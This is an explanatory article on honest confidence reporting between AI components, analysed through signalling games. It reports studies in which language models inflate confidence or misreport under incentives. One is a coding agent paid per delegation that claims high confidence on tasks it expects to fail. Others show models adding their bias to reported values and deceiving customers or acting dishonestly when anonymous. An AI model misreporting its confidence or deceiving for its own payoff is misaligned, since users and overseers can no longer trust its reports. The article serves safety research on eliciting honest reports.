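# Honest communication between AI components: private information and signalling games

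## What does it mean for an AI component to report honestly, and what is a signalling game?

AI systems often divide a task among several components, or modules. For example, one language model might plan, another write code, and a third search documents, while ordinary software runs the calculations. A coordinator, which may be another model or the human user, decides which component's output the system relies on. A simple rule for the coordinator is to ask every component how likely it is to succeed at the task, give the task to the one that reports the highest probability, and take a safer option when no probability is high enough.

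*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes a software engineer who asks an AI coding agent how confident it is about each feature, then either delegates the feature or writes it herself. Delegating costs a fee c and may fail. Writing it herself takes effort e, which is greater than c, and always succeeds. A finished feature is worth r. She does better to delegate when the agent's chance of success exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r, which is 0.7 if the feature is worth 10, her effort is 5 and the fee is 2. This rule is only as reliable as the agent's reports. If she takes them at face value, 0.7 is also her approval threshold, the reported confidence above which she lets the agent act. An agent whose revenue grows with every delegation then has a reason to report more than 0.7 whatever its real chance of success.

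AI safety researchers care about this because several plans for supervising advanced AI depend on what AI systems report. In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks how AI models will choose what to reveal as they become more strategic, and whether better mechanisms can improve disclosure. If people could trust a model's reports, they might use it to supervise or design other models. The same theory might also show when people can safely use a model that is trying to manipulate them. The agenda takes its tools from economics, with the caveat that training can change an AI sender's payoffs in response to its earlier actions, which most economic models do not allow for.

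### Ignorance, misreporting and corruption

Suppose a component reports 90% confidence on task after task but keeps failing. It may lack an accurate estimate of its own reliability, it may have an accurate estimate but report something else, or it may send an accurate report that is changed before it reaches the coordinator. These three faults look the same to the coordinator, but each needs a different repair.

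A report is honest if it equals what the sender believes about its own chance of success. Reports are calibrated if they match actual success rates, so that tasks reported at 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time. Suppose a module's chance of success is 0.9 on half its tasks and 0.3 on the other half, so that it succeeds on 60% overall. If it cannot tell the two halves apart, believes its chance is always 0.9 and reports 0.9, it is honest but badly calibrated. If it can tell them apart but reports 0.6 every time, its reports are perfectly calibrated but dishonest, and useless to a coordinator who needs to know which tasks to hand over. A calibration check on the reports alone therefore cannot establish honesty.

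In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a language model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that favoured a false statement about the same fact. They measured honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. These figures are a poor guide to confidence reports from current systems, because the models date from early 2025 or before and the questions concerned facts about the world, not a model's own chance of success. The method still applies to such reports, because judging a report dishonest requires a separate measure of the belief behind it.

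To measure a model's confidence, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares a probe's estimates with a reasoning model's stated confidence on factual questions. The stated confidence was too high, while a probe on the model's hidden state, at the point where the chain of thought ends and the answer begins, was far better calibrated. The probe was poor at picking the right answer from several candidates. It mostly detected which questions the model could handle, which is more useful to a coordinator deciding whether to hand over a task.

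A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its internal confidence. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the model Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 under all 19 image conditions, including a low-light condition in which it got 22% of answers right. Its internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better. This is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.99 for internal confidence, and near 0.5 in most conditions for stated confidence. The model is very small and was tested on about 100 items per condition, and larger models may do better.

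None of this implies a motive. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats such cases as a readout failure, in which the information exists inside the model but the process that generates text does not pass it on. Arghal and colleagues instead tested how a language model responds to an incentive. They assigned it the role of an agent that earns a fee for each delegation and told it its true probability of success, so a lack of self-knowledge could not explain the results. The model still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Changing the incentives would not fix a readout failure unless training on the new incentives also connects the model's internal state to what it writes.

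Corruption can enter between components, for instance when a summarising agent drops the qualification from another agent's answer. It also makes the other faults harder to diagnose. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies language-model agents that play a coordination game over corrupted communication and state their confidence. The game has no independent right answer, so the calibration measure compares honest agents' confidence with how well their original actions matched the public outcome. That outcome depends on everyone's play, so an honest agent may score badly because corrupted messages changed how the others played. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), corruption and misreporting occur together. The models' internal states contained a clear signal that the input was corrupted, but their stated confidence responded only to whether the output looked plausible.

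### The game and its equilibria

Economists use signalling games to study the incentive side of the problem. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) surveys the field, which began with job markets in which a worker knows their own ability and an employer sees only their education. The game has an informed sender, here the component, and an uninformed receiver, the coordinator.

Play begins with a random draw of the sender's type t, which is whatever the sender privately knows. For a component this is usually its chance of succeeding at the present task. Both players know the prior π(t), the probability of each type before anyone speaks, but only the sender observes the type itself. The sender then chooses a message m. Its strategy q(m | t) gives the probability of each message for each type. On seeing m, the receiver revises the prior by Bayes' rule:

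μ(t | m) = π(t) q(m | t) / Σ π(t′) q(m | t′),

where the sum runs over all types t′. The receiver then takes an action a, and both collect payoffs, which may depend on the type, the message and the action. When the message itself has no effect on payoffs, the game is one of cheap talk.

In this set-up, a sender "privately knows" its type if its message can depend on that type. An internal signal that a probe can read but that never influences the output does not count, so a component with a complete readout failure is ignorant for the purposes of the game. The model also assumes that the coordinator knows how often each type occurs and what the component gains from each action. The second assumption is less secure than the first when the component is a commercial agent or one whose training rewarded something unintended.

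The standard solution is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Wolitzky (2024) defines by three conditions in *Lecture 3* of a course on game theory. First, every type sends only messages that maximise its expected payoff, given how the receiver responds. Second, after any message that some type sends, the receiver's action is a best response to the Bayesian belief μ. Third, after a message that no type sends, the receiver's action need only be a best response to some belief, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. This freedom is why signalling games often have many equilibria.

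Equilibria differ in how much the messages reveal. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a message that no other type sends, so the receiver learns the type exactly. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message and the receiver learns nothing. In a semi-separating equilibrium, the messages change the receiver's belief but leave some uncertainty about the type. Definitions differ when all types randomise over several messages in the same way. Wolitzky is willing to call this pooling, while *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) defines terms so that it counts as semi-separating, even though the messages reveal nothing.

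In both pooling and babbling equilibria, the message does not depend on the sender's type. In a babbling equilibrium, the receiver's action does not depend on the message either. In a pooling equilibrium, the receiver may be ready to react sharply to a message that no type sends, and the prospect of that reaction can be what keeps all types sending the same message.

Sahitaj and colleagues call an equilibrium strict when each sender type has one message that is strictly better for it than every other, and the receiver has one strictly best action after every message. Any player who deviates from a strict equilibrium therefore does worse. A babbling equilibrium with two or more available cheap-talk messages can never be strict, because the sender's choice of message doesn't affect what the receiver does, so the sender does equally well with any of them.

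### One module, two types

The calibration example becomes a complete game once the coordinator has an alternative to the module. The module is either strong, with a 0.9 chance of success, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. Each type has probability one half, and the module observes its type. It then sends "high" or "low" at no cost. The coordinator either uses the module, receiving 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, or takes a fallback worth 0.7.

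| | Coordinator uses the module | Coordinator takes the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's expected payoff | 0.9 if strong, 0.3 if weak | 0.7 |
| Module that shares the coordinator's payoff | 0.9 if strong, 0.3 if weak | 0.7 |
| Module that earns a fee for use | 1 | 0 |

With honest reports, the coordinator uses the module when it is strong and the fallback when it is weak, for an average success rate of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8. With no information, using the module would give ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6, so the coordinator always uses the fallback and gets 0.7. Honest communication therefore raises the average success rate by 0.1. With partial information, the coordinator should use the module whenever the probability that it is strong is at least 2/3, because the module's expected success rate is then at least 0.7.

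Suppose first that the module shares the coordinator's payoff and that the coordinator believes what it hears. A strong module gets 0.9 by reporting "high" and 0.7 by reporting "low". A weak module gets 0.7 by reporting "low" and 0.3 by reporting "high". Neither type gains from a false report, and the coordinator does best to follow both messages, so truthful reporting is a separating equilibrium. The equilibrium is also strict, but it would stop being strict if there were a third message, "very high", that the coordinator treated exactly like "high", because the strong type would then be indifferent between the two.

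Babbling is also an equilibrium of this game. If the coordinator ignores all messages and takes the fallback, the module receives 0.7 whatever it sends, so it may as well send "high" for both types. The coordinator is then right to ignore the message, because it carries no information. Sobel points out that this can happen in any cheap-talk game, even when the players' interests are identical. Shared goals therefore make honest reporting possible but do not guarantee it.

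Now suppose the module earns 1 whenever the coordinator uses it and 0 otherwise. If the coordinator acted on "high", a weak module would gain 1 by sending it, so truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium. A little exaggeration would do limited harm. If the strong type always reports "high" and the weak type does so a fraction x of the time, the probability that a "high" comes from a strong module is 1/(1 + x), and the coordinator can profitably act on it as long as x is at most one half. The coordinator's average payoff is then 0.8 − 0.2x. But a weak module gains by reporting "high" whenever the coordinator acts on that report, so x rises to 1. Since both types now report "high", the coordinator ignores the report and never uses the module, and even a strong module, which would have succeeded nine times in ten, earns 0.

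The module goes unused in every equilibrium, whatever code it uses for its messages. All the messages it sends in equilibrium must lead to use with the same probability, because otherwise both types would switch to the message most likely to get them used. If that probability were above zero, the coordinator would have to believe after every message that the module is strong with probability at least 2/3. But Bayesian beliefs, averaged over the messages, must equal the prior of 1/2. As Sobel explains, costless messages can influence the receiver only if different types prefer different actions, and here both types prefer the same one.

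Reports can separate the types without being honest. If a strong module always reported "low" and a weak one "high", and the coordinator understood the code, the coordinator would still get 0.8, although every report would be false by its ordinary meaning. A receiver can correct for a known distortion like this, but not for pooling, which makes the types indistinguishable. Arghal and colleagues found that the reporting behaviour they measured in a language model destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% came from information the reports no longer contained, so better interpretation by the user could recover only the rest.

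### Noise and regularisation

Writers on communication between agents use "noise" for at least three things. Channel noise is random loss or alteration of a message between sender and receiver. Noise in the evidence affects what a player learns about the type, as when a module's test of its own ability sometimes gives the wrong result. Noise in an agent's choices means that the agent occasionally sends a message other than the one that serves it best.

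The example shows why the location of the error matters. If the module shares the coordinator's payoff and reports honestly, but the channel reverses one message in ten, a "high" that reaches the coordinator comes from a strong module with probability 0.9 and precedes success 84% of the time. The coordinator's average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.77. If the channel reversed a third of all messages, the payoff would fall to 0.7 and listening would be pointless. If the channel is reliable but the module's self-test is wrong one time in ten, the coordinator's payoff is again 0.77, but the honest report is different. The module should put the probability of success at 0.84 after a good test result and 0.36 after a bad one, and it is both honest and calibrated if it reports those numbers. With the noisy channel, a strong module's honest report was 0.9, which the coordinator would have found too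 high.

Channel noise also restricts the beliefs that the definition of equilibrium allows. When both types send "high" over a perfect channel, the coordinator never receives "low", so the definition allows any belief about the sender's type after "low". If the channel sometimes turns "high" into "low", the coordinator does receive "low", and Bayes' rule sets that belief equal to the prior.

If each type sent the wrong message one time in ten, this noise in choices would lower the coordinator's payoff by the same 0.03. But the types may err at different rates. In the shared-payoff game, a strong module loses 0.2 by wrongly reporting "low", and a weak one loses 0.4 by wrongly reporting "high". The logit equilibrium, an equilibrium of noisy best responses, assumes that mistakes become rarer as the loss from them grows. Under that assumption, the strong module errs more often.

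Regularisation, unlike noisy choice, is a term that a designer adds to an agent's objective. One common form rewards randomness in the agent's choices, so it is easy to confuse with noisy choice. Another penalises distance from a reference policy, such as the model's behaviour before its latest round of training. This pulls the agent towards the reference policy, whether that policy reports truthfully or always reports "high". The weight on the regularisation term is called the temperature, and at temperature zero the agent simply maximises its payoff.

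## When can costless messages be believed?

### Partners with the same goal

The philosopher David Lewis used a signalling game in 1969 to explain how messages could acquire a meaning without an earlier language for agreeing on it. The world is in state A or state B, and only the sender sees which. The sender sends "red" or "blue", and the receiver, who sees only the message, chooses act A or act B. Both players get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise, so they want exactly the same thing. A component that shares all the coordinator's goals is in the sender's position when it has to tell the coordinator which of two tools fits a task.

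Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, gives the players' average payoffs when the two states are equally likely:

| Sender's strategy | Receiver: A after "red", B after "blue" | Receiver: B after "red", A after "blue" | Receiver: always A | Receiver: always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" in state A, "blue" in state B | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| "Blue" in state A, "red" in state B | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
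| Always "red" | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always "blue" | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Lewis used the term "signalling systems" for the two combinations that earn 1. If either player alone changes strategy, the payoff falls to ½ or 0, so both systems are strict equilibria. Huttegger shows that in any game of this kind with equal numbers of states, messages and acts, the strict equilibria are exactly the signalling systems.

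"Red" means A in one system and B in the other, and the players do equally well with either. Telling the truth in this game means using the receiver's code. The code is a convention, because each player has a reason to follow it if the other does, and a different code would have worked as well. Lewis thought that players settle on the code that stands out. Huttegger objects that a code can stand out only to players who already partly understand each other, and that understanding is what Lewis set out to explain. The objection is stronger for components that learn a private code together from scratch than for components built on language models, because English already links the word "high" to high confidence.

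Pooling is also an equilibrium, as it was for the module that shared the coordinator's payoff. If the sender always sends "red" and the receiver always chooses A, each gets ½. The more likely one state is than the other, the less the players lose by pooling. If state A occurs nine times in ten, a receiver that ignores the message and always chooses A is right 90% of the time.

With three states, the players can get stuck using messages that convey only some of the information. Suppose states A, B and C are equally likely and there are three messages. The sender says "red" in both A and B, and in C it sometimes says "blue" and sometimes "green". The receiver chooses act A after "red" and act C after the other two, so it is right two times in three. The sender can't improve on this alone because no message leads the receiver to choose act B. The receiver can't tell B from A after "red", and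 it would lose by choosing act B after "green", which currently always means C. Both would gain if "green" came to mean B, but they would have to change together.

Huttegger examined which of these outcomes survive when strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mix of strategies led to a signalling system. A substantial share led to something worse when the two states were not equally likely, or when there were three or more states, whatever their probabilities. These worse outcomes are fragile, however. If senders happen to stop saying "green", the receivers' response to it no longer affects anyone's payoff, so it can drift to act B. Senders then gain by using the word again.

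Amadae compares Lewis's account of truthfulness with that of the philosopher John Searle. On the game theorists' account, senders signal truthfully when their interests align with the receiver's, and deceive when motives are mixed and they calculate that false information will serve them better. Many components have mildly mixed motives, because they do better when the system succeeds but also gain something from being used.

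### A sender that wants slightly more

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender can convey when its interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. Their model applies to a coordinator that must decide how far to rely on a component, for instance what share of a batch of tasks to give it. The component knows its chance of success, ω, while the coordinator initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The coordinator chooses a degree of reliance a between 0 and 1 and loses (a − ω)², so it wants a to equal ω. The component loses (a − ω − b)², so it always wants b more reliance than the coordinator does. Both know the bias b.

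Suppose the coordinator could work out ω from every message and set a = ω. The component would lose b² each time. But a component with chance ω could reduce its loss to zero by sending the message that a component with chance ω + b would send, because the coordinator would then set a = ω + b. Every component whose chance is at most 1 − b can gain this way, so full revelation is not an equilibrium. Discounting the reports does not help, because if the coordinator subtracts b from every report, the component adds 2b, and the exaggeration grows until reports reach the top of the scale, where the coordinator can no longer tell them apart.

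Messages can still convey some information if imitating a stronger component would lead to a higher action than the imitator wants. Suppose different messages lead to two actions, a < a′. A component prefers the one closer to its ideal, ω + b, so it prefers a if ω + b is below their midpoint and a′ if it is above. The values of ω for which components choose a given action therefore form an interval, and a message reveals only which interval contains ω. A component at the boundary t between two intervals is indifferent between their actions, so t + b is the midpoint of a and a′. Since a is an average of chances below t, it cannot exceed t, so a′ must be at least 2b above t. Neighbouring actions are thus at least 2b apart, which leaves room for only a finite number of them.

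The lengths of the intervals follow from the same condition. Because the prior is uniform, the coordinator's best response to an interval is its midpoint. If t₀, t₁ and t₂ are three successive boundaries, indifference at t₁ requires

t₁ + b = ½ [(t₀ + t₁)/2 + (t₁ + t₂)/2],

which rearranges to

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b. This sum must equal 1, and ℓ must be positive, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if

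2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133, and the others have lengths 0.333 and 0.533. The component can therefore report that its chance is below 0.133, between 0.133 and 0.467, or above 0.467, and the coordinator responds with reliance of 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. A component with a chance of 0.133 does best with reliance of 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.3, so it is indifferent between the two lower messages.

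To find the coordinator's average loss, note that guessing the midpoint of an interval of length ℓ gives an average squared error of ℓ²/12, and that ω falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals. The component's average loss is b² higher, here 0.0025. At b = 0.05 the possibilities are:

| Outcome | Lengths of the intervals | Coordinator's loss | Component's loss |
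|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling (one interval) | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Two intervals | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| Three intervals | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Full revelation (not an equilibrium) | none | 0 | 0.0025 |

The component would also be better off on average under full revelation, so it would commit to telling the truth before learning ω if it could. Once it knows ω, it has an incentive to exaggerate, and the coordinator's resulting suspicion leaves them both worse off.

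All three equilibria in the table are possible, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the players reach the most informative one. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2020) proves that both players' losses fall as the number of intervals rises, so they agree on which equilibrium is best. This result holds for a large family of distributions that includes the uniform, normal and exponential. Messages still name intervals when the prior is not uniform, but the limit on the number of intervals changes. With a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower bound, an equilibrium exists for any finite number of intervals, whatever the bias. Some limit always applies to a component's confidence reports, because a chance of success lies between 0 and 1.

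Crawford and Sobel's general existence theorem, which economists have relied on for decades, is correct, but its original proof contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, gave a counterexample to those statements and a corrected proof.

### Components with a stake in being used

A usage fee can produce the bias b. Suppose the component bears a share s of the coordinator's loss and earns a fee f per unit of reliance. Its payoff is −s(a − ω)² + fa, which is highest at a = ω + f/(2s), so its bias is f/(2s). If it bears the whole loss (s = 1), a fee of 0.1 produces the bias of 0.05 in the example. Because the bias depends on the ratio of the fee to the component's share of the loss, a designer can make reports more informative by reducing the fee or increasing that share.

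A mild stake removes the most information at the top of the scale, where the intervals are longest. At b = 0.05, a component that succeeds 95% of the time sends the same message as one that succeeds half the time, so the coordinator gives both a reliance of 0.733 and cannot tell from the message whether the chance of success exceeds 0.7. Low reports are more precise because a component has less reason to understate its ability.

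Asking a simpler question doesn't remove the bias either. Suppose the coordinator asks only whether the chance of success is above one half. In the two-interval equilibrium, every component with a chance above 0.4 answers yes. The coordinator can allow for this by setting reliance at 0.7 after a yes and 0.2 after a no, but it cannot move the boundary to 0.5 by rewording the question.

An equilibrium with two intervals requires 4b < 1, so babbling is the only equilibrium once the bias reaches 0.25, which happens when f is half of s. If the component bears no loss, its payoff rises with reliance whatever its chance of success, so its messages can convey no information, like those of the module that earned only a fee in the earlier two-type game.

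Truthful reporting is easier to sustain in that two-type game when the module also shares in the result. Suppose the module receives a share s of the coordinator's payoff plus a fee f whenever the coordinator uses it. A weak module gets 0.3s + f by claiming to be strong and 0.7s by admitting that it is weak, so it reports truthfully as long as f is at most 0.4s. How much a bias such as this fee matters depends on how far apart the types are. Here, a weak module can only imitate a much stronger one, and it loses a lot from the coordinator's resulting mistake. When chances of success vary continuously, a module can imitate one that is only slightly stronger and lose almost nothing, so even a tiny fee rules out full revelation.

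### Language models in the Crawford–Sobel game

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested whether language models behave as this theory predicts. A model received a value of ω to six decimal places, the bias (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12) and its payoff rule, and sent one short message. The main prompt was neutral, a second told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed accurate and honest communication. Each combination of model, bias and prompt used the same 200 values of ω.

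This design, which the researchers fixed in advance, required 12,000 calls across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They then added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and two more prompts, for a total of 39,569 logged calls. They left Llama out of the pooled results because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format.

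The receiver was a statistical procedure that estimated ω from each model's messages. To measure how much a message revealed, the researchers divided the scale into 20 equal bands and calculated how much the receiver's estimate reduced uncertainty about which band contained ω. A score of 0 corresponds to babbling and 1 to full revelation. They counted a model as over-revealing if it scored more than 0.05 above the most informative equilibrium, or if its messages divided the scale into more intervals than any equilibrium allows. The most informative equilibrium is a suitable benchmark because revealing more is inconsistent with any equilibrium, whereas a sender that reveals less may be playing a less informative one.

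| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they always revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. At a bias of 0.12, their score was 4.5 times the equilibrium value. Whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty made almost no difference.

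Every model reported ω exactly when it had no bias, and typically reported ω + b when it had a bias of b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver that knows this can subtract b to recover ω, so the biased reports reveal nearly all of the sender's information, but they are not honest in the sense of matching what the sender believes.

In another test, the researchers told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium contains. They then checked whether its message named one of the correct intervals and whether that interval contained ω. As a control, they gave the models a number two higher than the correct one, for which no equilibrium exists, and counted how often a model still named an interval from the true equilibrium. The ranges below cover the four positive biases.

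| Model | Correct interval when told the right number | True interval when told an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% |

Only the reasoning models could produce the equilibrium intervals, and all of them did so at least some of the time. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash gave clear evidence of working out the equilibrium, since it sometimes overrode the impossible number. GPT-5.5 tended to comply with messages such as "Interval 9", so it may have been filling in a formula for whatever number it received. The formula for this textbook case is probably in the training data, and the prompt also revealed that equilibrium messages name intervals. The control was incomplete for GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, which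 each had fewer than 90 messages at one bias.

These percentages are more reliable than the scores for the same test because they come directly from the message text. The researchers' original procedure for estimating ω treated "Interval 7" as the number 7, so GPT-5.5 scored 0.170 at b = 0.01 even though 80% of its messages named the equilibrium intervals. Correcting this raised the score to 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529.

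### Why do the models reveal so much?

One explanation is that training has made the models honest enough to give up a payoff. Training can affect deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests models on *KnownLieBench*, a set of 112 customer-service cases. The model acts as a company's agent and knows that the customer is owed something the company would rather deny. The rate of deception varied widely across model families, and fine-tuning for honesty reduced it.

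The results from the Crawford–Sobel game fit this explanation badly. An honest sender would have reported ω whatever its bias, but the models added their bias to ω even when the prompt stressed honesty. The results are consistent with a weaker version, in which training has made models reluctant to withhold information but willing to distort it slightly.

People also often reveal too much, though they have had no such training. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews laboratory experiments in which human senders communicated more than the theory predicts and some receivers gave biased messages too much weight. Whether language models copy these habits from human text is an open question.

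Other experiments suggest that how honest models are depends on the situation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) placed models from six families in simulated organisations and changed the rules one at a time. Most models, including reliably honest ones, turned to deal-making when they received a salary or to deception when they were anonymous. The study concludes that their honesty behaves "more like a strategic equilibrium than a fixed trait". In the resource-sharing game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents misled their neighbours about their intentions but almost never committed the worst betrayal the game allowed. The study suggests fear of retaliation as one possible reason for this restraint. Arghal and colleagues' coding agent claimed high confidence on most of the tasks it expected to fail, which also shows that an incentive can stop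 a model from reporting what it knows.

The other explanation is that the models fail to act strategically. The models without extended reasoning may lack the ability. When asked outside the game what action each player would want, they answered correctly in 65% of cases, and Llama made most of the errors. The reasoning models answered correctly in 91% of cases and could often name the equilibrium intervals when told how many there were, but they never played the equilibrium without that hint. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that these models are able to act strategically but are not inclined to.

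Even that conclusion may underrate the models. The prompts did not specify whether the receiver knew the sender's bias. If a sender expects the receiver to take its number literally, its best report is ω + b, because the receiver will then choose exactly the action the sender wants. On this reading, the models did act strategically, but they reasoned only one step ahead and did not expect the receiver to correct for the exaggeration.

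The receiver in the experiment did correct for it, and against such a receiver the models would have lost more by playing the equilibrium. At b = 0.04, a sender that reveals everything loses 0.0016 on average, while one that reports only which of the four equilibrium intervals contains the state loses 0.0148. Telling a model the number of intervals increased its loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. This is because the researchers fitted the receiver to each model's messages afterwards, much as if the model had committed in advance to a way of reporting. Kazıklı and colleagues note that when the sender does commit in advance, the intervals disappear, and there are equilibria in which the message is a linear function of the state, as ω + b is. The experiment therefore gave the models no reason to be vague. Reinforcement-learning agents, which practise the game and adjust to the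 receiver's responses, do convey less as the bias grows.

Telling the sender in its prompt that the receiver knows b and will subtract it would help distinguish between these explanations. An honest model would still report ω, although the receiver would then rely on it less than either of them wants. A model reasoning one step ahead would report ω + 2b, and one playing the equilibrium would name an interval. Hasani Balyani and colleagues propose a related test as their next experiment, in a setting where vagueness is advantageous.

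## Can costs or checkable evidence make a claim of reliability credible?

### A test that only strong modules take

Free messages from a module that earns 1 whenever the coordinator uses it convey nothing. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies the same problem in hiring, where every applicant wants the employer to think them productive. In its main example, each applicant is worth either 1 or 2 to the employer, who pays applicants what it expects them to be worth. Education does not affect productivity, but y units of it cost a less productive applicant y and a more productive one y/2.

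Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, and the employer then finds that educated applicants are worth more, as it believed.

A coordinator can do the same with a test that costs a strong module c_H and a weak one c_L, if it uses only modules that have taken the test. The test is worth taking for a strong module if c_H is at most 1, and not worth taking for a weak one if c_L is at least 1. It therefore separates the types when

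c_H ≤ 1 ≤ c_L.

If the test costs both types the same, both take it when the cost is below 1 and neither does when it is above 1. Spence therefore treats the assumption that a signal costs less as ability rises as critical. He adds that this may be true for one kind of job and not for another, so a test that sorts good coding modules from bad ones may be useless for search modules.

Trial tasks have this property. Suppose a module must solve one trial task and can try as often as it likes, at a cost of z per attempt. A strong module that succeeds on 90% of attempts needs 1.11 attempts on average, and a weak one that succeeds on 30% needs 3.33. Their expected costs are z/0.9 and z/0.3, so the trial separates them for any z between 0.3 and 0.9. Since either type could eventually pass, the coordinator learns from the module's willingness to start rather than from the pass itself.

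Signals of this kind can be wasteful. Raising y* makes Spence's productive applicants pay more for education without giving the employer any new information. These applicants may even be better off without signalling. If they make up 80% of applicants, an employer that cannot tell the groups apart pays everyone 1.8, whereas with signalling they keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. The trial task can be wasteful too. Even at z = 0.3, a strong module spends 0.33 on it, or 0.17 per task averaged over both types, while separating the types raises the coordinator's success rate by only 0.1. If the attempts use real resources worth that much to the designer, the system is better off with the fallback.

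### Costs too small to separate the types

When c_L is below 1, a weak module would take the test if the coordinator always used modules that took it. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) argue in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* that very small cost differences can still help, but their proof has a gap. In their model of conflict between two groups, free reassurances convey nothing because every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate. They claim that reassurances convey some information if they cost slightly less for senders who mean them. But when the costs are small, the sender chooses conflict after its reassuring message, so the receiver has no reason to cooperate.

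The idea works for the two types of module. Suppose that claiming to be strong costs a strong module 0.05 and a weak one 0.1, and that the coordinator uses one claimant in ten. A strong module gains 0.05 on average by claiming, so it always does. A weak module breaks even, so it loses nothing by claiming half the time. A claimant is then strong with probability 2/3. At that probability the coordinator is indifferent between the module and the fallback, so using one claimant in ten is a best response.

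Claims now carry information, but the coordinator still gets only 0.7 on average, because whenever it acts on a claim, it would do equally well by not acting on it. If it committed in advance to using slightly fewer than one claimant in ten, weak modules would stop claiming and its average payoff would rise to about 0.71. More generally, the most it can gain from such a commitment is 0.1 × c_L.

### Lying costs and inflated reports

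The cost of a false claim, c_L, deters a weak module from claiming to be strong. The separation condition allows the strong module's cost, c_H, to be zero. A cost that falls only on false claims therefore avoids the waste of a test, because no module makes a false claim in a separating equilibrium.

That is true with two types that are far apart, but *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that with a continuous range of types, senders lie in equilibrium and incur the cost of lying. The paper starts from Crawford and Sobel's game and adds a lying cost that grows with the distance between the message and the truth. A component with chance of success ω loses k(m − ω)² for reporting m, on top of its original loss of (a − ω − b)² when the coordinator chooses reliance a.

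Suppose the reports reveal ω, so that the coordinator works it out and sets a = ω. If the component imitates one whose chance is higher by a tiny amount δ, the extra reliance is worth 2bδ to it. The imitation raises its report by m′(ω)δ, which adds 2k(m − ω)m′(ω)δ to its lying cost. Neither a higher nor a lower report is tempting when the two are equal:

(m(ω) − ω) m′(ω) = b/k.

A component with no chance of success does not exaggerate, so m(0) = 0, because the coordinator's estimate of it cannot fall any lower. As the true chance of success ω rises, the exaggeration m − ω increases towards b/k and levels off.

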